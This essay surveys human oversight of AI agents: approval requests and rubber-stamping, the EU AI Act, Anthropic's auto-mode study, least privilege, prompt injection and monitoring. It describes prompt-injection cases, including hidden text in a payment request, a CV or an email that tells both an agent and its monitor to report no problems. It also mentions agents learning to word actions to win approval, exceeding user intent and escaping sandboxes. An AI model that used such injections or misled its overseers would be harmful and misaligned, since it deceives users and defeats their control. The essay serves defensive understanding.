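p × q × L > c

Suppose the assistant that was meant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake gets 1% of purchases wrong, its user would catch 90% of the mistakes if asked, and answering each question takes time she values at 30 cents. Asking about a €600 plane ticket saves her €5.40 on average, so the assistant should ask. Asking about a €3 bag of flour saves her less than 3 cents. If the assistant became 100 times as reliable, even asking about the ticket would save her only about 5 cents on average. She might still want to be asked if she couldn't afford to lose €600.

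The formula's result also depends heavily on q. If the user approves everything without reading it, asking takes up her time and prevents nothing. Shavit and colleagues said a deployer must give the user enough context to understand what she is approving, and warned that someone with many decisions to make will hurry each one. One remedy they raised, as an open question, was a minimum review time. A forced delay would stop a user from approving an expensive action by reflex, but it can't make her think about the action while she waits.

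They also suggested that agents should periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. This would help when a user forgets about an agent. For example, she might ask an agent to keep looking for cheaper flights, book one herself a week later, and forget to stop the agent. No single search would be risky enough to need approval, but a weekly time-out would remind her that the agent was still running.

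Some of their suggestions would reduce the need for approvals. Developers can give an agent sensible default behaviour, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money, or choosing the least disruptive action that achieves the goal. The user could overrule these defaults. Developers can also train an agent to notice when a goal is unclear and ask the user about it, especially if the answer would change what the agent does next.

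A clarifying question, such as "Would you accept less than the full €90?", has an advantage over a request for approval because it comes before the assistant has settled on anything and makes the customer think about what she wants. But agents that ask too often are tiresome, and the answers may contain private information. Shavit and colleagues also warned that knowing more about a user does not guarantee that a system will serve her well, because some systems had learned to tell people what they seemed to want to hear.

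### Five roles for the user

Approval is one way to divide the work between a person and an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
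| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch, and can press an emergency off-switch |

The essay describes a hypothetical agent that does the same research task at each level, with the same model and tools. At level 3, the agent asks what kind of report the user would like. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm, so the user can get through the whole task without forming an opinion.

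This scale is easier to apply than the definitions of agenticness from 2023, because a deployer chooses the user's role and can describe it. The essay proposes certifying agents by their level on the scale. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body with evidence that the agent never operates above a certain level. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate, which would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then let a person do more and more until it succeeded.

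The essay also rightly criticizes company safety frameworks that test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as earning its own money, with no human involvement. An agent that needs one click of approval to earn the money is about as risky as one that needs none.

The same argument weakens the certificates, because an agent certified at level 4 effectively operates at level 5 if its user approves everything. The essay recognises the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" and recommends the approver's role for work with many low-stakes decisions. Where mistakes would be serious, it prefers level 1, with the person in charge throughout. This is stricter than the white paper, which relied on approval for the actions that matter most.

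### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, which is broader than approval and includes understanding, watching, correcting and stopping a system. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy, applies only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

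- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The list describes what a person must be able to do, but it doesn't require the agent to get her approval before acting. An agent that screens job applicants could reject hundreds of them without approval and still satisfy Article 14, if a recruiter could understand what it was doing, overrule it and switch it off. Other laws might still prevent this. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing.

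Article 14 requires something like approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to the police or to migration, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

This flexibility makes sense because the Act requires oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and setting, and nobody could sensibly approve every step of a system that makes thousands of small adjustments an hour. The preamble adds a protection that works even when nobody is paying attention. According to *Recital 73*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override.

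*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) used the Act's 2021 draft as an example of how not to regulate oversight. The three law professors, who hold quite different views about algorithms, took no position on whether people or machines should make a given decision. They objected that the draft made nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a combined system. The provider had to make oversight possible, and the company using the system had to follow the provider's instructions, but no one had to train the overseer, give her authority within the company or arrange her shifts so that she stayed alert.

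The final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not specify how many decisions one person can properly oversee in a day. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, a newspaper-style opinion column, complains that nobody says how to meet the requirement or how anyone will enforce it. This is a little unfair, since Article 14 is fairly specific about what overseers must be able to do, but there is no test for whether they are doing it.

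Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and people's refusals prevent it from finishing them, it might learn to describe its actions in whatever way makes people more likely to approve them.

### Why approval turns into a rubber stamp

Governments were requiring people to check algorithms' decisions well before Auto-GPT. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised that a person had discretion to disagree with it, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these approaches with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight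 that any of them requires.

The rules about "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to get around, since an agency can add a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. But people who really can overrule an algorithm often do it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, frequently overruled an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

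Green did find some evidence that people can catch a tool's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. But a rule that assumes people will catch mistakes needs evidence from the job it covers.

Crootof and colleagues attribute this common mistake to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator sees that algorithms lack judgement and people have it, so adds a person and expects the best of both. The result can just as easily combine a machine's inflexibility with a person's slowness. People also lose skills they no longer practise, so they get worse at checking the work as the machine does more of it.

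People who approve an agent's actions can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with effort. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an instrument showed the staff that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor's core. The staff took actions that uncovered the core. A user who approves an agent's action is in a similar position if the program describes the action wrongly or leaves out the part that matters.

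Telling people to be more suspicious may not help. The captain of the USS John McCain, a destroyer, distrusted its faulty new navigation system and often ran it in manual mode, which switched off safeguards he did not know about. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

Most of this evidence comes from officials, pilots and operators, and an agent's user differs from them in ways that could help or hurt. She knows what she wanted, so she can easily spot the mistake if an agent asked to buy ingredients proposes a plane ticket to Japan. But she may face far more decisions than a judge does, about commands she only half understands. Since nearly all of an agent's proposals are harmless, she may come to believe that checking is a waste of time after approving hundreds of them with perhaps one expensive mistake.

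Even people whose whole job is to check can give in to this. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded AI models' answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

Crootof and colleagues list purposes of approval that don't depend on catching errors, such as preserving the dignity of people affected by a decision or slowing a process down. Even a careless approver slows an agent down. She may also take the blame for its mistakes, which helps the company more than it helps her. A regulator who wants approval for one of these reasons should say so, because a rule that succeeds in slowing agents down may be useless for catching their errors.

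### A day of 200 actions

The obvious alternative to asking about everything is to ask less often and expect more care. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, one of which is harmful, and the figures below are invented but plausible. A user who glances at each action for five seconds spends about 17 minutes and might catch half of such errors. If the program instead selects the ten riskiest actions, and she studies each for a minute, she spends ten minutes. Suppose that the selection includes 80% of harmful actions, and that careful review catches 90% of those it sees. She then catches:

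0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%

| Method | Time per day | Chance of catching the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 200 actions | 17 minutes | 50% |
| Study the ten riskiest | 10 minutes | 72% |
| Study the ten riskiest and glance at the rest | 26 minutes | 82% |

Selective review is faster and more accurate only if the program is good at choosing which actions a person should check. With the other figures unchanged, it has to select at least 56% of harmful actions for selective review to catch as many as the quick glances do. Ten actions picked at random would include the harmful one only 5% of the time. A program that looks for payments and deletions would do much better, but it could still miss the email that accepts €40.

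The result also depends on how many errors careful review catches. If the prompt leaves out the context and careful review catches only 60% of errors, selective review catches 48% overall, slightly fewer than glancing. The assumption that glancing catches half of errors could also be wrong. If a tired user catches only 10%, almost any sensible way of choosing which actions to review will catch more.

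Neither method is reliable enough to prevent serious harm. If a user works 250 days a year and her agent proposes one harmful action a day, she would miss about 125 of them by glancing and 70 by selecting. That may be tolerable if the harm is a badly named file, but if it is a deleted customer database, she needs a way to prevent the action that doesn't depend on her noticing it.

### What developers do in practice

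Programmers were the first people to use capable agents all day, so most of the evidence comes from them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents daily, so they should have been among the people best able to oversee an agent.

The users rarely watched their agents work. One said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". They put more effort into preparing the agent and reviewing its results. Before it started, they wrote instructions, listed things it must never delete and worked out a plan with it. When they reviewed the results, most relied on shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, and that a quick look would reveal any problem.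 Some simply trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before.

How carefully developers checked an agent's work depended on the job. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demo. This is a sensible way to divide attention, and the researchers do not regard the shortcuts as laziness.

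The study is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made constant watching less necessary. The interviews relied on the developers' own accounts and didn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. If 99% of an agent's proposals are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them.

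Other figures suggest that people wanted the program to stop asking for approval. About half of command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without it, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, which is in effect Auto-GPT's continuous mode.

To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the program replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, a decline that Shavit and colleagues had feared.

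The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They were working in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, and they may have assumed the study's organisers had made it safe. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace approval requests with an automatic check that lets its product run longer. But the effect was large, and it agrees with decades of research on automation. Even if ordinary users rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

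### Whether selective or automatic approval solves the problem

People seem to be better at judging a plan than a list of commands. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, but only 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, so the figure shows that they were reading the plans, not that they caught 39% of the dangers. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while it is still easy to change.

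An agent can depart from the plan its user approved. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because of gaps between the goal, the plan and what the agent does. That seems too strong in the case of the developer who read every line of the code her agent wrote, but reasonable for anyone who approves a plan and then leaves the agent alone for a day.

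Anthropic's answer is to have a second AI model approve most actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" skips this check for actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and for edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. The second model checks the rest and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

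In the study with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have caught 89.6%, so adding a person who clicks through requests would have improved the result by about half a percentage point.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the check would have missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

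In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the record of earlier versions. Another person could also misjudge what the user wants, but the user herself knows, which is the best argument for asking her about the few actions where her intention is in doubt.

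Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

The results are strong evidence that an automatic check is safer than a user who has stopped reading approval requests. They provide much less evidence about how the check compares with a careful expert making a single important decision, and Anthropic accepts this. It says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of critical systems, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to those systems themselves.

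That advice is hard to follow in practice. A user who has not looked at her agent's work all morning may get a request because the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row. She then has to make sense of a long task just when something may be going wrong. Crootof and colleagues wanted designers to plan for this kind of handover, and thought that an automatic safe stop was sometimes better than passing control to a person with no time to react.

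Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and treat steering an agent, monitoring it and auditing its work afterwards as separate practices. Green's proposal would go further by requiring a government agency to publish evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. Few companies that sell agents could produce such evidence today. Anthropic's experiment is a start, and it suggests that many of these companies would fail to show that their oversight works.

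In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Many Claude users now have to switch on approval, which was the default in Auto-GPT.

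## Limiting an agent's tools and permissions

Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent a harmful action even when the person approving its actions fails to notice it. If the refund assistant has no access to the customer's bank account, it can't spend her money. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege: each person or program should have only the access its task requires.

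In the summer of 2023, security bodies applied to language models the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. It suited agents better than most of that year's proposals. A deployer could list what an agent program was able to do, even though nobody could predict everything GPT-4 would output, and nobody had to define an AI agent first. The main difficulty is that people give agents tasks without having worked out the steps, so they often don't know what access a task requires.

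### Excessive agency

In August 2023 OWASP, the nonprofit that lists common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for applications built on language models, with "Excessive Agency" as the eighth entry. OWASP's *LLM08* defines this as a weakness that lets an application do damage when its model produces unexpected or ambiguous output, whatever the reason. The model may have invented a fact, misread a badly written instruction or followed an attacker's text. The entry gives three root causes.

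An agent has excessive functionality when it has tools that its job doesn't need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents might pick a ready-made plugin that can also change and delete them, or forget to disconnect a plugin that the team tried and rejected. The remedy is to remove unneeded tools and choose narrow ones. OWASP advised developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible, such as one that runs any command on a computer. An agent that only has to save its results needs only a tool that writes files. By this standard, OpenAI's browser plugin was sensibly designed, since it could fetch pages but not submit forms. Zapier's plugin offered 50,000 actions, far more than any single task could need.

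A tool has excessive permissions when other systems let it do more than it needs to. A tool meant only to read a product database may log in with an account that can also delete records. A tool may also use one powerful account for everybody, so that an agent working for one user can open every user's files. The remedy is to give the tool a read-only account, or to have it log in as the user it is working for, with as few rights as possible. The database will then refuse a deletion even if the model requests one and the tool passes the request on. OWASP wanted the receiving system to check permissions because a model that has already gone wrong is unreliable at deciding what it should be allowed to do.

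The third cause is excessive autonomy, where an agent takes high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without an independent check. OWASP recommended requiring a human to approve such actions, but this protects users only as long as they read the requests.

### Why an agent may obey a stranger

An agent program combines its standing instruction, the user's goal and whatever the agent has found into one long text, and the model predicts what should come next. Nothing in this process reliably separates orders from material the agent is only supposed to read. A stranger who can get text into what the agent reads may therefore be able to direct the agent and use the access the user granted it. This attack, called prompt injection, requires neither the user's password nor any contact with her computer.

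Many programmers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a website. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers can train it to give some passages priority, or mark outside material as data, but these methods only make an attack less likely to work. Blocking suspicious phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

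He suggested thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its greater ones. In one of his examples, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant can't log in to the recruiter's system, but can exploit the access the model already has.

### The NCSC's warning in 2023

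The same official had given a similar warning two years earlier. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, published on 30 August 2023, describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant answers questions about customers' accounts and carries out their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a payment request that contains hidden text. Later, the customer asks whether she is spending more this month. The assistant reads her transactions to answer, and the hidden text causes it to send her money to the attacker.

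He advised treating language models like beta software. An organisation might let customers try such a product, but it "might not let that product be involved in making transactions on the customer's behalf". This mild wording left the decision to each organisation. His more useful advice was to design the system so that its owner could accept the worst outcome of anything the model had permission to do. A bank that did this could still offer an assistant that explained spending, if it could accept what a hijacked assistant might tell a customer.

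A companion post from the same day, Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, said that no failsafe protection against prompt injection existed. It proposed adding fixed rules on top of the model to block damaging actions even when someone had prompted the model to take them. For example, a bank could block the assistant from paying any account that the customer had never paid before. Ordinary software can enforce that rule without reading the attacker's text, so the text can't change how the rule is applied. However, the customer would have to make the first payment to any new recipient, such as a landlord, herself.

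A comparison with invented figures shows why the NCSC preferred limits to filters. Suppose a filter stops 99% of injection attempts, and a successful attempt can take €10,000. One attempt then costs the customer €100 on average. A cap of €100 on everything the assistant may ever spend limits her loss to the same amount without any filter. But attackers can try again. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 63% chance of getting past the filter at least once and taking the €10,000:

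1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker who keeps trying can get past a filter, and may succeed more often than these figures suggest by learning from each failure. With the cap, the user still can't lose more than €100, but the assistant can't make larger payments such as rent.

### An email assistant at three levels of access

OWASP's main example was an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them, so a malicious email could make the assistant send spam from the user's account. The developer could have prevented this with a read-only plugin, a login that only allows reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" herself.

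Suppose the user runs a small business and is deciding how much access to give such an assistant.

| What the assistant may do | What it could do if hijacked or mistaken | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Leave out an urgent email, or report a false change to a supplier's bank details as genuine | Write and send every reply |
| Read and draft | Also write a reply that reveals a confidential price or accepts a bad offer, which she may send without noticing | Check and send every reply |
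| Read, draft and send | Also send such replies, spam or private files in her name before she knows about it | Deal with the exceptions, and with any mistakes she discovers later |

If the assistant has permission only to read, it can do harm mainly by misleading the owner. She could lose money by paying a false invoice, but she has a chance to check it first. This protection depends on the assistant's other tools. If it can also browse the web, it can pass on what it has read, because even opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. A deployer therefore has to assess permissions in combination, since ones that look safe separately can be dangerous together.

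An assistant that only drafts emails saves the owner most of the typing, but she has to approve each draft, and people who do this tend to stop reading what they approve. The email service may also offer a single permission that covers both drafting and sending. The deployer would then have to rely on the agent program to block sending, and a fault in that program could let the assistant send emails.

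An assistant that can send email is the most useful kind, especially for someone who gets 200 routine booking requests a day. The deployer can restrict whom it writes to, for instance to people the owner has written to before. OWASP also recommended limiting the rate of sending. With a limit of 20 emails an hour, an assistant hijacked for eight hours could send 160 emails instead of thousands. This would greatly reduce spam but do very little to prevent the leak of a contract, since that takes only one email.

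### Whose permissions an agent should have

A user can also misuse an agent's access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to a company's files. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, although the employee has no right to delete them. Under OWASP's 2023 advice, the agent would have acted with that employee's permissions, so the deletion would have failed.

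The NCSC's 2025 post passes on an even stricter idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should fall to that person's level. Together with least privilege and OWASP's rule about users, this gives a simple test:

permitted actions = what the task needs ∩ what the user may do ∩ what the text's author may do

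The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in all of the sets. A stranger can email the business owner but can't read her other emails or write in her name, so after reading the stranger's email, her assistant should be able to do almost nothing. It couldn't even look up the order a customer was asking about. The restriction would also have to last as long as the text stayed in the agent's memory. In a program like Auto-GPT, which stores what it reads and summarises it in later prompts, this could be the rest of the job.

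Dividing the work among agents can recover some usefulness. ASD recommends separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. A reader with no other tools could extract an order number and an amount from the customer's email. A second agent, without access to the email, could then look up the order. A field that accepts only a number cannot carry hidden instructions, although the number may be false. The method suits refunds better than a request such as "sort out whatever this customer is upset about", where the second agent would need to know what the customer wrote.

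The same problem affects least privilege in general. An engineer can work out what access a payroll program needs because the program does a fixed set of things. People like agents because they can state a goal and leave the steps open, but the fewer steps they specify, the harder it is to say in advance which permissions are unnecessary. Deployers therefore have a reason to grant too many. In another of ASD's examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews this access only at the start. An attacker who has taken over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

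ASD proposes that an agent's credentials expire when it finishes the job, and that a central system check each request instead of relying on a decision made at launch. Agents could not change their own privileges. This would leave an attacker much less to steal, but someone or something still has to decide whether each new request is reasonable. Fixed rules will sometimes block access that the agent needs, and a person who gets too many requests will start to approve them without checking them.

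### Network limits and sandboxes

OpenAI's white paper, by Shavit and colleagues, took a similar approach to actions that an agent should never take, suggesting that it might be prudent to keep agents from controlling weapons at all. The developer could build such a limit into the model, the deployer could write it into the agent program, or the user could set it.

They warned that fixed restrictions might work less well as agents became more capable, because an agent could get a forbidden result through an allowed action. For example, an assistant that can't make payments but can send email might persuade its owner's bookkeeper to make one without the owner knowing. The agent wouldn't need hostile intent, since asking a colleague is a normal way to get something done. ASD gives a simpler case, in which an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates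 because they require restarts. A list of permitted actions can't easily rule out such results, because the same action may be useful in one situation and harmful in another.

Shavit and colleagues recommended strong network controls, so that agents could reach the outside world only through monitored channels. They also suggested sandboxes, closed environments where a program runs without access to anything else. Sandboxes would be especially useful during development, when nobody yet knows what a system can do. But they doubted that sandboxes could hold highly capable agents, and the escapes from test environments in 2026 partly confirmed those doubts.

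The NCSC addressed these risks in interim advice published on 20 August 2026, after several of the incidents had become public. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants networks to block an agent's connections by default where possible and allow only those on a list. A refund assistant might need the email service, the shop's website and the model, and every other connection would fail. The agency also advises organisations to run the agent separately from the systems that support it, since an agent may find weaknesses in its own controls, and not to rely only on safeguards inside the model or the agent program. These measures would make an escape harder, but they would not stop the email to the bookkeeper, which would use the permitted email service.

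The white paper offered no practice against hijacking, but its limits on actions would still have reduced the damage, whether an agent made a mistake or followed a stranger's instructions. However, it gave deployers no advice on how an agent's permissions should change when it reads text from untrusted sources. OWASP and the NCSC had published at least the beginnings of such advice almost four months earlier.

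### Security guidance in 2025 and 2026

OWASP has kept its three causes of excessive agency but moved the entry up its list, from eighth in 2023 to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* added other agents as a possible source of trouble. An agent that an attacker has compromised can mislead the agents it works with.

The 2026 edition, published on 4 August, also drew on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed in first place because practitioners ranked it first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. This is plausible, and some victims may also never realise what happened, since their records show only an agent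 using its normal permissions. But the incident count is poor evidence that injection is now the main cause of harm.

The incidents give more support to limits on permissions. In OWASP's announcement of its new list (2026), Michael Bargury said that expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company, Zenity, sells security for agents. Still, removing access that an agent never uses is valuable whether mistakes or attacks are more common.

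In May 2026, ASD and its partner agencies gave the most cautious official advice. They said organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They also advised organisations to start with little access and extend it in stages, and to consider whether they could use a simpler tool or drop the task. The agencies distinguish agents from other language-model systems by almost the same four characteristics that Chan and colleagues listed in February 2023. They also acknowledge that organisations increasingly use agents in critical infrastructure and defence, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them to low-risk tasks.

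Much of the newer work concerns how to enforce limits while an agent is running and what to do when they fail. In September OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to help turn its general advice into controls that operate while an agent runs. In October the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, listed ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

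Least privilege was the closest thing to practical guidance on agents in 2023, but nobody had to follow it, and the newer documents don't make it mandatory. The American practices are voluntary, the joint guidance describes itself as general material, and the NCSC's August advice is a blog post that formal guidance will eventually replace. Agencies can revise advice as quickly as agents change, but it can take a long time to have an effect. As David C pointed out, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, and it took about a decade of breaches to produce the safer defaults that have made such attacks rare. Those defaults relied on a method that properly separates commands from data, and nobody has yet found one for language models.

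## Monitoring a running agent and shutting it down

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The refund assistant needs access to the customer's email account to do its job, and that access is enough for it to accept €40 for headphones that cost €90. Once the agent is running, the customer's only remaining protection is for somebody to notice the mistake and stop the agent.

Monitoring and shutdown therefore work as one mechanism. A stop button helps only if the user learns that something is wrong in time to press it before the agent finishes. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering an automatic safeguard or human review.

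The delay between the alarm and the stop matters too. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and a person responds after half an hour, the agent will have taken another 300 actions. A deployer can avoid this by checking each action before the agent takes it, but every check slows the agent down.

### Reasoning, logs and a second AI

OpenAI's white paper suggested three ways to monitor an agent. One is to read its reasoning. Agents built on language models usually write out their thinking before they act, as Auto-GPT did before each command, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Shavit and colleagues wanted deployers to show it to users, who could then spot an agent that was pursuing the wrong goal. An email accepting €40 doesn't show why the assistant accepted, but the chain of thought might show that it had taken its goal to be closing the case quickly. The white paper also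 suggested showing users what the agent received from its tools and from other agents, which could reveal a stranger's attempt to manipulate it.

Later research supports the idea. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This is plausible because a plan can appear in the reasoning before the agent does anything suspicious.

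Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent's stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning. Early studies had found that models sometimes did not rely on the chain of thought they wrote, so reading it could give a user false confidence. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something is no better, since it is likely to make up an explanation. They also thought future systems might work better if they reasoned in a compressed form that people can't read. They left open whether agents should have to do all their reasoning in ordinary language, including when they communicate with one another.

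The second way is to keep a log of the agent's actions. Shavit and colleagues suggested this for actions that are easy to undo, and wanted the log to include the agent's reasoning so that the user could see each action in context. It makes sense for the agent program to write the log, because it carries out the actions and the model might describe them wrongly.

A complete log soon becomes too long to read. The white paper noted that agents were already producing thousands of words per action. An agent that takes 200 actions a day and writes 2,000 words for each would produce 400,000 words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 27 hours to read them. A shorter log would be readable, but someone would have to decide what to leave out.

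The third way is to have a second AI system read the reasoning and the log, and check them against what the user wanted. This monitor could be a classifier, which sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, or a language model that reasons about what it reads. It is much faster and cheaper than a person, and may detect things a person can't, such as instructions hidden in an image. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that using one advanced agent to monitor another is now typical.

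Monitoring an agent adds to the cost of running it. If the same model reads everything the agent writes, the bill may double, and it rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the job correctly, so a smaller monitor may sometimes be good enough. They also worried that deployers would cut back on monitoring to undercut each other on price. A customer can compare the prices of two refund assistants more easily than the quality of their monitors.

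Whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. Suppose a shop's email contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to accept €40 and report no problems. The agent follows them, and the monitor then reads the same email in the log and follows them too, so nobody finds out. A deployer could show the monitor only the customer's original request and the agent's actions. That would keep most of the attacker's text away from the monitor, but would also leave it with less evidence of why the agent acted.

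Logs also expose the user's private information. To check the refund assistant properly, a monitor may need to read the user's emails, and the deployer may have to store them. Shavit and colleagues feared that people who knew this would censor themselves, and that authoritarian governments could use monitoring to control people. Users can reduce the risk by running their own monitors, but few of those seeking a refund will know how.

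### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

harmful actions flagged = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

harmless actions flagged = 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

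The monitor raises about 109 alarms, and fewer than 10 are real. A person who spends five minutes on each will work for about nine hours and find nothing wrong in more than nine out of ten. She may well start to dismiss alarms without reading them, as people do with approval requests.

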